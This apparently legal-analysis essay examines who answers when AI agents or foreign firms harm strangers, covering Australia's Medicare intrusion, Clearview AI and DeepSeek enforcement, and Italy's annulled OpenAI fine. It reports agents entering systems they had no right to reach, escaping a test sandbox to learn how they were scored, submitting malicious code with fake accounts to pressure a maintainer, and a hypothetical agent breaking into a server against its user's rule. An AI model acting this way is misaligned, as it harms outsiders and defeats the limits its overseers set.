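Uber's software applied preset rules to drivers who had a contract with the company. In June and July 2026, by contrast, AI agents in the full sense of the term acted against organisations and people who had no dealings with whoever was running them. All three incidents happened during tests. OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, was responsible for two. In the third, a British government institute was testing a model built by Anthropic, an American competitor of OpenAI. Like the carpenter in Uruguay, the outsiders were strangers to the deployer, but they had an identifiable defendant with money. The legal rules discussed here cannot be applied when nobody can find out who operates an agent.

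### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia where researchers look up aggregated figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's research team had assigned the agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent used an unreleased model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it took both public and non-public data from the Medicare site.

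Most of the dates below come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises these documents. Dates are in Australian time, so American accounts put the intrusion on 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the intrusion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the portal at around 4 or 5 a.m. |
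| 12 August | 54 | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | 84 | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | 88 | The agency confirms the vulnerability, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre receives a report |
| 19 September | 92 | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident |
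| 24 September | 97 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York |
| 29 September | 102 | OpenAI apologises in a blog post |
| 6 October | 109 | An OpenAI executive apologises to a parliamentary committee in Sydney |

It took 92 days for the Prime Minister's office to learn of the incident. OpenAI took 54 days to record it and another 29 to tell the Australian government, where nine more days passed before the office knew. The email arrived in the middle of the night, and staff opened it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. According to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that his colleagues chose that inbox because they had seen a technical problem and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He said that in retrospect they should have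 gone directly to government officials.

In the email, OpenAI said that the model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It also acknowledged that its models had accessed aggregate health statistics. Its review found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, other personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept access. Stone (2026) reports in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that the government has also found no evidence of access to patient records, which are held in a system separate from the portal.

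Besides Medicare, the Australian systems involved included those of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that agents took data from at least five government websites.

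### Who has to tell the victim

Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare intrusion if OpenAI had not sent its email. The government's response therefore depended on a voluntary message from the company responsible. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that held the data to notify, and only when the breach involves personal information. In this case that organisation was the victim, and its portal held aggregated figures.

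Fortune (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the company promised a framework for reporting attacks by escaped agents on 5 September. OpenAI emailed Services Australia five days later.

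Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". The delay mattered because a victim who hears early can close the security gap, save its logs before they are overwritten, and check whether someone more dangerous got in the same way. OpenAI now promises to notify those affected immediately. It is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, and by October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the committee that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner".

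Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting, but White quotes the concern of Carly Kind, Australia's Privacy Commissioner, that companies asking for new rules "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already". In the United States, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies in October to report incidents and repair the harm, and warned them against delay. California's SB 53 goes further in one respect by requiring developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. But they report to the state, so the law would not have alerted the Australian government.

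### What Australia obtained

Australia received two apologies, a hearing and several promises. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend the hearing and sent Kwon, who flew from the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic had already declined to attend a Senate hearing on 1 October, citing short notice, and the Senate cancelled that hearing. An Australian committee has little power over a witness who stays in California, so it heard from the people the companies chose to send.

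The government also set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies. It plans AI safety legislation for 2027, which may include mandatory reporting. As far as public reports show, it had obtained no criminal charge, court ruling or compensation by early December. When Albanese announced the incident, he said there would "obviously be legal consequences". His tone was milder after the written apology. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that he described the company as constructive and open. Pearlman notes that Albanese's government wants American AI companies to invest in Australia.

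Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, thought Australia should prosecute OpenAI. He said in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that the company could have prevented the intrusion by disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would have ended the test, because an online research task needs some internet access, but OpenAI could have limited the sites its agent could reach.

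### Criminal offences and the privacy tort

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese asked for urgent advice on whether an offence had occurred and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. Jurisdiction is probably easier to establish than intent, because Australia's Criminal Code extends its computer offences to conduct abroad that has a result in Australia. Section 478.1 of the Code punishes unauthorised access to restricted data, but the prosecution must prove that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised.

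The law firm Sparke Helmore, writing about the Hugging Face break-in and three similar incidents at Anthropic, thinks intent could be hard to prove when a model acts outside its parameters. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed by Information Age, calls agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent cannot have a guilty mind, so the prosecutor must prove what the company that deployed it intended. OpenAI's staff intended the agent to find figures on medicine spending, and no report suggests that any of them wanted it to enter a closed system.

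The Criminal Code may offer a way around this. A court can attribute intention to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly permitted an offence, and a corporate culture that tolerated the conduct can count as permission. A prosecutor would want to know whether anyone at OpenAI knew about the German wiki before 19 June and let similar tests continue. But the court would first have to accept that the software's act was the company's own.

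Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which concerned simple trading programs, not AI agents. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led the programs to trade at about 250 times the market price, and one side argued that the other had knowingly profited from a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the program, found no such knowledge, and upheld the trades. An AI agent can take steps that no programmer or user thought of, so if a court applied the same test to it, the company behind it could escape liability because the agent behaved unexpectedly.

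Since June 2025, Australians have also been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy. Only individuals can sue, and the defendant must have acted intentionally or recklessly. If the agent reached no personal information, nobody can sue on this basis over the Medicare portal. If it had copied patient records, each patient would have needed evidence of what OpenAI did and why that was reckless. Sparke Helmore thinks an individual might be unable to get that evidence.

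That evidence is mostly in the United States, where OpenAI keeps the agent's logs and its staff's messages. OpenAI offered Services Australia a briefing and "supporting evidence", but it can choose what to hand over when it cooperates voluntarily. Australian police can ask the American authorities for assistance. A private claimant can use section 1782 of Title 28 of the United States Code, which lets a federal court order a person or company in its district to produce evidence for a foreign case. The court may refuse, and the claimant has to pay a second set of lawyers.

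### Hugging Face and the California lawsuit

Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, noticed suspicious activity itself and reported it to law enforcement, according to The National (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own models, which had escaped from a controlled testing environment (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*). According to PBS, the agents were supposed to have no internet access, but got online and inferred that Hugging Face held the solution to their test. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, concluded instead in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. It also concluded that about 700 agents took part.

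California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the *Los Angeles Times* report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has its head office in San Francisco, so the state is suing it at home, as the drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam. As with the Dutch fines against Uber, a penalty paid to the state would not compensate the victim. Hugging Face would need a claim of its own or a court order in its favour.

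Australia could also sue in California, where the defendant, its assets and most of the evidence are. American courts hear claims by foreign governments that the United States recognises. The amount at stake is probably small, since the known loss is the time officials spent on investigation and repair.

### The British test and state immunity

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity test. The agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The institute says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that the agent had internet access and the model's cyber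 safeguards were off.

The deployer here was part of a state, and under state immunity one country's courts do not hear claims against another country, with some exceptions. Suppose the maintainer lived in Ohio and had lost a month's income cleaning up the project. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 has an exception for wrongful acts that cause injury or loss of property in the United States. In *Doe v Ethiopia* (2017), an American living in Maryland alleged that the Ethiopian government had infected his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed the case because the exception requires the whole wrongful act to take place in the United States, and part of it had happened abroad. If the test was run from Britain, the maintainer's claim would probably fail for the same reason.

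The maintainer could also invoke the exception for commercial activity. Private companies test AI models for money, and American courts consider the nature of an activity rather than its purpose. But malicious code and fake accounts do not look much like trade, so the argument seems weak. Other countries limit immunity differently. In 2022 the High Court in London allowed a Saudi dissident living in Britain to sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones, despite its claim of immunity.

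Immunity would therefore probably block a claim in Ohio against the British government, but it would not protect that government in its own courts. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 allows people, including foreign claimants, to sue it in England for wrongs committed by its employees. The maintainer would have to sue abroad, much as the drivers from Lisbon and Britain did in Amsterdam.

Such a claim would be about the staff, not the agent. According to Solicitors Journal, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's non-binding statement of July 2026 on AI and private law in England and Wales found that vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for its workers' wrongs, does not directly fit AI systems because they are not legal persons. An employer may still be liable for a human employee's use of AI at work. The maintainer would argue that the institute's staff were careless to leave the internet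 connection open while the safeguards were off. The maintainer could also sue Anthropic in the United States, since it has no immunity, but Anthropic could reply that the institute had chosen the settings.

### Negligence towards a stranger

The main claim for a victim without a contract is negligence. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a discussion paper published in May 2026 by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology authority, works through a hypothetical case. More than 20 lawyers, academics and officials contributed to the paper, including employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

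In this case Alice uses a personal assistant agent from Company Y, whose terms make her responsible for anything it does. She has told it to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step. She asks it to sign her up for a popular class when registration opens at midnight. The agent needs her details, but Z, the cloud provider that stores them, is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into Z's servers. Z suffers further downtime, and some of its customers lose money to identity theft after their data leaks. In its recorded reasoning, the agent acknowledges that it would normally consult Alice, but notes that she is asleep and the class may fill up. In both this story and the Medicare incident a month later, an agent could not get the information it needed and took it from a system it had no right to enter.

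Z and its customers would have to establish four things:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed them a duty to take care. The working group agreed that harm was foreseeable, but Singapore law also requires a close enough relationship. Y had none with Z's customers, and a duty to them might amount to a duty to the whole world. Some members replied that companies with more control over an agent are closer to its potential victims.
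- **Breach.** The defendant took less care than it should have. The model's developer might have had to train it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, while Y might have had to test the agent and give users a way to supervise it. Alice need only behave like "a reasonable non-technical user", and she had already told the agent to ask.
- **Causation.** The carelessness caused the loss. The agent's written reasoning suggests that it would have ignored better instructions too, but such reasoning is not always a faithful record of how a model reached its action.
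- **Remoteness.** The loss was of a foreseeable type. The law does not require anyone to foresee exactly how it came about. A company that deploys a trading agent can foresee financial loss from bad trades, so it may be liable even if the loss comes from theft. Whether a break-in is a foreseeable type of harm from an assistant that books classes is open to argument.

Most of the group thought that courts could handle many cases by adapting existing law, and Solicitors Journal reports that the British taskforce reached a similar view. But the Singapore paper recognises that harm could happen even if everyone involved takes reasonable care, in which case a negligence claim fails and the victim bears the loss.

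Some of these difficulties are smaller when the agent is under test. Alice's case involves a model developer, a toolmaker, Company Y and Alice herself, and the victims would have to find out which of them was at fault. In the Medicare incident, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, so it cannot blame a customer's instructions. It also chose to run a model without its usual safeguards. Each incident also makes it easier to prove that later ones were foreseeable. When the UK institute replayed its scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. After that, a tester who relied on a written warning to the model would struggle to argue that an attack was unforeseeable.

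The duty of care is still a problem, because Services Australia had no relationship with OpenAI. The type of loss is also a problem, because common-law courts are often reluctant to compensate financial loss in negligence when there was no injury or physical damage.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. In the classic English example, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the courts held a landowner liable without proof of carelessness after water from his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Some members of the Singapore group thought an agent's unexpected behaviour resembled the water's escape, while others hesitated to call agents dangerous things. Solicitors Journal mentions a comparison with animals. In common-law countries the keeper of a wild animal is liable without fault, but the owner of a domestic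 one is usually liable only if they were careless or knew it was dangerous.

Supporters of strict liability argue that it spares victims a dispute over who in the chain was at fault. One version would make a group of companies jointly liable, or require one of them to pay first and recover shares from the others. Critics in the Singapore group feared that companies facing unlimited claims would stay out of the market, that users would become careless, and that a company with thorough safeguards would pay as much as one with none. Supporters answered that even careful companies release agents knowing that the agents are unpredictable. The group considered compromises, such as capping damages or restricting the rule to high-risk uses, but did not recommend any of them. EU member states must introduce strict liability for defective software by 9 December 2026.

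These objections weaken when a company is testing its own agent. There is no user who might become careless, and the company decides when to run the test and what the agent can reach. A powerful model running with its safeguards off is also more like the wild animal than a booking assistant is. Limiting strict liability to such tests would address much of the worry about unlimited claims, but it would not help the carpenter, who was harmed by an ordinary commercial agent.

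### Whether American law reaches rogue agents

A foreign victim who sues OpenAI in California benefits from AB 316, a state law in effect since January 2026. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that the law stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. OpenAI could not defend itself against Australia by saying that the agent acted by itself, but it could still argue that nobody could have expected what the agent did.

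Yao proposes that courts read an agent's log to find where it left the task a person had authorised. He compares this to the rule that an employer is responsible for a worker who takes a detour while doing the job, but not for one who abandons the job for private purposes. The Medicare agent was still looking for the figures OpenAI had asked it to find, so by this comparison its intrusion was a detour, and OpenAI should be responsible for it.

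American politicians and lawyers disagree about whether existing law is enough. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting on the dispute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law makes AI safer than new rules would. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that existing law might hold nobody responsible if an agent did something for which a human could be prosecuted. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, which creates the same problem as Australia's Criminal Code. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also finds gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

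Weil's warning applies most strongly to financial losses. A person physically injured by an agent might well win a negligence claim, because negligence does not require intent. But in 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a large gas leak recover purely economic losses through negligence. Hugging Face and Services Australia could face the same objection, unless a court treats interference with a computer system as property damage.

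Two proposals in Congress would change this. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This standard is close to negligence, but victims would not have to prove that the developer owed them a duty. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable even if they took reasonable care. Under her draft, Australia would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but it would still have to show that the intrusion caused a loss worth suing over.

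## Data regulators against companies abroad, from Clearview AI to DeepSeek

Someone who cannot afford a lawsuit abroad can complain to the data regulator at home, which investigates at no charge. The Dutch regulator could act against Uber because the company had its European head office in Amsterdam. European regulators have also acted against Clearview AI, an American face-search company, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, neither of which has an office in the EU, and against OpenAI, which had none when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT and DeepSeek's app were chatbots, and Clearview's software is a search tool whose results a person has to interpret. Although none of these is an AI agent, a regulator pursuing the foreign deployer of an agent would rely on the same rules.

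### How the GDPR covers companies with no EU office

Article 3(2) of the GDPR applies the regulation to companies without an EU establishment in two situations. Point (a) covers companies that use people's data in connection with offering them goods or services in the EU, paid or free, and point (b) covers companies that use it in connection with monitoring their behaviour there. Both points apply to people in the EU whatever their nationality, so they protect a Brazilian student in Madrid. Britain kept equivalent rules for people in the UK when it left the EU.

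A website does not count as an offer to Europeans just because they can open it. Regulators look for signs that the company wanted European users, such as prices in euros or a version in Greek. Point (b) will often matter more to a stranger harmed by an agent. If the carpenter lived in Porto instead of Uruguay, the Singapore debt-collection firm would still have offered her nothing, so a regulator would have to argue that listing her as a bad payer is part of monitoring how people behave with their debts. That argument is plausible but not certain.

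### Local representatives

Article 27 requires a company covered by Article 3(2) to name a representative in an EU country where some of the affected people are. Companies that use data only occasionally and at low risk are exempt. Regulators and individuals can write to the representative instead of the company. The representative must also keep a record of how the company uses personal data and show it to a regulator on request.

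A claimant cannot sue the representative in the company's place. In *Rondon v LexisNexis Risk Solutions* (2021), a man sued the British representative of an American company that kept a database for anti-money-laundering checks. The High Court in London struck out the claim because a representative is not liable for the company's own breaches. The EDPB had taken the same view in 2019. Appointing a representative also does not give the company a lead authority, because a representative is not an establishment.

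Companies that ignore the GDPR also tend to ignore its requirement to appoint a representative in the EU. In 2021 the Dutch regulator fined LocateFamily.com, a website that publishes people's addresses and phone numbers, €525,000 for not having one. The fine was hard to collect because the company had no European office.

### Clearview AI's database and the orders against it

Clearview copies photographs of faces from public websites and social media. Its software maps each face using facial vectors, lists of numbers describing its features, and stores the result in a searchable database (11KBW, 2025). A customer uploads a photograph of an unknown person and receives the closest matches. In 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid for thefts in Louisiana after a Clearview search pointed to him. He spent almost a week in jail, though he said he had never been to Louisiana.

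Most people in Clearview AI's database have never dealt with the company. Privacy organisations complained to regulators in five European countries in May 2021, and other regulators acted on individual complaints or on their own initiative.

| Regulator | Date | Fine | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | January 2021 | None | Delete one complainant's facial vector |
| Australia | November 2021 | None | Stop collecting Australians' images and delete them within 90 days |
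| British Columbia, Alberta, Quebec | December 2021 | None | Stop collecting images there and delete them |
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop, delete, and name an EU representative |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Stop and delete |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop and delete |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for disobeying the order | Stop, and delete within two months |
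| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete one complainant's data |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million if the breaches continue | Stop the breaches |

The EU fines total €95.7 million, excluding the additional Dutch penalty. Hoan Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, responded to the French fine by saying the company had no office or customers in France or the EU. That addresses point (a), but the regulators relied mainly on point (b), which does not require customers in Europe.

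Ton-That also said that nobody can tell from a photograph whether a person is French, so Clearview could not delete French people's data. This has some merit, since a face in the background of a holiday picture doesn't show where the person lives. But Clearview built the database without sorting it by country, and accepting the argument would excuse any company that did the same.

### The British litigation

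Courts have examined Clearview's argument about jurisdiction most closely in Britain. The company says it serves only police and security agencies outside Britain and the EU, and European law does not govern their work. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator's decisions, agreed and overturned the fine. It found that Clearview was within the GDPR's territorial scope. According to *Clearview AI*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the tribunal reasoned that Clearview's customers monitored people and that the company's own use of the data was "related to" that monitoring. But the tribunal also found that the activity fell outside the regulation's material scope (the kinds of activity it covers), because EU law does not apply to foreign governments' activities.

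On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed this second finding. It criticised the lower tribunal for not explaining why the exclusion for governments should cover Clearview's own processing, according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*. It held that the Information Commissioner, Britain's data regulator, had the power to issue both the fine and the deletion order. But it did not decide whether the fine should stand and sent that question back to the lower tribunal, as the law firm RPC notes in *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026).

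The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) takes its account of the issues from the written argument of Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator. The judges must first decide whether Clearview itself monitors behaviour. If it does, the appeal fails, because the company does not claim a state's protection for its own activities. If only its customers do the monitoring, the judges must decide whether Clearview's processing relates to that monitoring and, if so, whether working for foreign states puts the processing outside British law.

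Clearview denies that it monitors anyone. It also says a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Privacy International replies that only governments can claim a government's immunity. This seems the better argument, because Clearview sells to states but is not part of one. If Clearview won, a company could put a database of British faces beyond British law by selling access only to foreign governments.

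As far as public reports show, the Court of Appeal had not ruled by early December 2026, so the Upper Tribunal's decision is the latest. Even if the regulator wins again, the First-tier Tribunal must still consider the regulator's May 2022 fine.

### Payment, deletion and the managers

Noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, said in October 2025 that European authorities had found no way to enforce their fines and bans against Clearview. No regulator has announced a payment. Australia's Privacy Commissioner decided in August 2024 to take no further action, without reporting that Clearview had deleted anything. Meanwhile the database grew from more than 20 billion images in 2022, according to the British regulator, to more than 30 billion in 2024, according to the Dutch one. The headline of Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces") gives a higher figure. She concludes that Clearview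 has tested Europe's enforcement tools and that they are doing badly.

American courts do not collect other countries' penalties. In *Huntington v Attrill* (1892), the Supreme Court distinguished laws that punish offences against the public from laws that compensate private people, and only a judgment under the second kind is likely to be enforced. The Hague Judgments Convention does not cover regulators' fines either. A European who won compensation from Clearview would therefore have a better chance of collecting it through an American court than regulators have of collecting their fines, though proving a loss from a copied photograph would be hard.

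Clearview may also be unable to pay. To settle a US lawsuit, it offered the people in its database a 23% stake instead of cash, when investors valued the company at about $225 million. European and British fines together come to roughly half that valuation. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that a federal appeals court has since vacated the settlement, partly because its benefits were comparatively "meager".

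There have been two attempts to hold Clearview's managers personally liable. When the Dutch regulator announced its fine against the company in September 2024, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could also fine the directors. He argued that directors are liable if they know of a breach, have the power to stop it and let it continue. The regulator has not announced such a fine. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and a manager who never travels to Europe would be hard to arrest. The threat could still matter to an executive with family or business there, but it would give claimants no money.

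### Italy's fine on OpenAI

Italy's data regulator, the Garante, had more influence over OpenAI because the company wanted to keep its Italian users. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from using Italians' data. OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it in late April after making changes the regulator had demanded.

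After further investigation, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a commentary by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, lists the alleged breaches: OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 fault to the Garante, had no legal basis for training its models on personal data, gave users too little information, did not check their ages, and had not run an information campaign that the regulator had ordered. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month campaign across Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

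By then OpenAI had an EU establishment, an Irish subsidiary incorporated on 24 March 2023, four days after the fault. The Irish regulator formally recognised it as OpenAI's establishment on 15 February 2024, which made Ireland the lead authority. The Garante had notified OpenAI of formal proceedings three weeks before that recognition and reached its decision more than eight months after it.

On 18 March 2026 the court in Rome annulled the whole decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion about companies that open their first EU establishment during an investigation. According to the opinion, the case then passes to the regulator in the country of that establishment, unless another regulator has already taken a final decision.

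The Garante argued that this rule applied only to continuing breaches. It had sent those to Ireland and kept the ones that, in its view, had ended before February 2024. The judge rejected the distinction for two main reasons. First, the opinion's stated scope is "mainly" continuing breaches, which implies that it covers others too. Second, to find out whether a breach had ended, a court would have to examine the facts before it knew which regulator was entitled to decide them. The judge also noted that other national regulators had sent their OpenAI files to Dublin.

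Under the ruling, national regulators can still deal with a matter that affects people only in their own country, take urgent provisional measures, or act when the lead authority declines a case. They could therefore still impose an emergency ban like the one of March 2023, but not a final fine.

### Who can act on ChatGPT's launch now

ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations, since the court never decided whether they were true. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary from a research group in Grenoble, argues that the regulator probably cannot. A lead authority has power because the company is established in its country, and OpenAI had no establishment in Ireland when it launched ChatGPT. On this view, the ruling removed Italy's power without giving it to another regulator, and the same would apply to every other EU country.

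The EDPB opinion seems to support ADVANT Nctm's view, because it says that a transferred case will continue before the new lead authority, which would be pointless if that authority could not decide it. But the opinion is guidance that does not bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on this. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is subtitled "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". By early December, no Irish decision on the launch and no appeal by the Garante had been reported.

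Italian users can still sue OpenAI in Italy, whichever regulator is in charge, and can win compensation without a regulator's finding. A fine was also easier to enforce against OpenAI than against Clearview. When OpenAI asked the Rome court in 2025 to suspend its €15 million fine, the judge required a guarantee for the full amount. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine* (2026) reports that the company provided it within two months. The final judgment released the guarantee.

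### How many fines survive

Alliance Risk, a commercial adviser on cyber risk, published figures on contested fines on 29 May 2026. According to PPC Land's *Eight years of GDPR* (2026), it counted €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since May 2018, of which courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, about €2.8 billion, nearly 40%. Six fines account for that sum:

- annulled: €746 million on Amazon in Luxembourg and €15 million on OpenAI in Italy;
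- under challenge: €1.2 billion, €265 million and €91 million on Meta, and €530 million on TikTok, all in Ireland.

The share is probably too low because it leaves out Uber's €290 million fine, which the company was already contesting, and the €825 million fine, which came later. Adding all three of Uber's contested fines raises the share to about half. Other new fines also change the total. Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026) reports that Ireland fined Google €403 million in September.

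A court can annul a fine even when the company broke the law. The Luxembourg court annulled Amazon's fine and sent the case back because the regulator had never considered whether Amazon was negligent, but it did not dispute that Amazon had breached the GDPR. A fine that goes unchallenged may also go unpaid. Clearview never formally objected to the Dutch fine, so that fine does not count as contested.

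In Ireland the main obstacle is delay. The regulator cannot collect a fine until a court has confirmed it, and Digital Watch's *Billions in data protection fines remain unpaid* reports that companies had paid about €20 million of the €4.04 billion imposed since 2020, while appeals held up the rest. But Meta and TikTok have subsidiaries in Dublin, so Ireland can expect to be paid if it wins. Appeals can also hold up orders that would protect people. In November 2025 the Irish High Court suspended an order for TikTok to stop sending Europeans' data to China, and The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026) reports that the regulator was reconsidering the ban by June 2026.

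### DeepSeek and the app stores

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. This was a weak answer under point (a), because the app had been available in the Italian versions of Apple's and Google's stores. On 30 January the Garante ordered the companies to stop using Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from both stores, so new users could not download it there even if DeepSeek ignored the order.

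South Korea's regulator got further by negotiating. DeepSeek named legal representatives there in February 2025, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and suspended new downloads on the regulator's advice. In April the regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without their consent, including text typed into the chatbot. It recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred text deleted. Downloads resumed on 28 April, ten weeks after they stopped, whereas the British fine on Clearview has been in litigation for more than four years.

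Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw its app in Germany or stop unlawfully sending users' data to China. The company did neither, and on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The two companies must examine the report promptly, but they decide for themselves whether the app is illegal, at least until someone takes their decision to court. A platform that knowingly keeps illegal content available can become liable for it.

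Acting against an intermediary works better than fining a foreign company when the company needs the intermediary to reach people and the intermediary has local business to lose. DeepSeek needs the app stores, and Apple and Google have offices, customers and revenue in Europe. Clearview is harder to stop this way because it collects its pictures from public websites and sells to police elsewhere. European regulators can act only against its users in Europe. In 2021 Sweden's regulator fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) for using Clearview. Even if the fine stopped Swedish officers from searching the database, it could not remove Swedes' pictures from it.

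Regulators may also be able to keep up this pressure when they cannot impose a final fine. According to *Establish, Then Escape?*, a dozen European regulators are investigating DeepSeek in parallel. If DeepSeek opened an office in Dublin and had it recognised before any of them imposed a fine, the Rome court's reasoning would stop them all from fining it. They could still take urgent provisional measures against the app.

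Removing an app prevents new downloads, but it does not delete copies already on people's phones or conversations already stored in China, or undo what people have done because of the chatbot's answers. Blocking an agent likewise does not undo its past decisions. If a regulator persuaded an email provider to block the bill-collecting agent, the agent could not use that provider to warn anyone else's customers, but the carpenter's customers would already have read their warning. An intermediary can correct the decision itself only if it holds the record. For example, the operator of the shared list of bad payers could delete the carpenter's name, even if the Singapore firm never answered her.

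## A faulty cross-border purchase by a shopping agent

Someone whose shopping agent buys the wrong thing usually has contracts with both the shop and the company that supplied the agent. She is better placed than the outsiders whom agents harmed during testing, because she does not have to prove that a stranger owed her a duty of care. Her difficulty is that most purchases cost less than an hour of a lawyer's time.

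In this invented example, Lena lives in Leipzig, Germany, and subscribes to an AI shopping agent from a US company. The agent searches shops, fills in orders and pays with her card, and she has told it to spend no more than €400. She asks it for a made-to-measure blind for a bedroom window 120 cm wide. The agent finds a workshop in British Columbia, Canada, and enters "120" in an order form that takes inches. The blind costs €320 and shipping €60. The workshop lets customers cancel within 24 hours, but the agent sends Lena a message confirming a 120 cm blind, so she sees no reason to cancel. Three weeks later she receives a blind more than three metres wide, and the workshop gives no refunds on made-to-measure goods.

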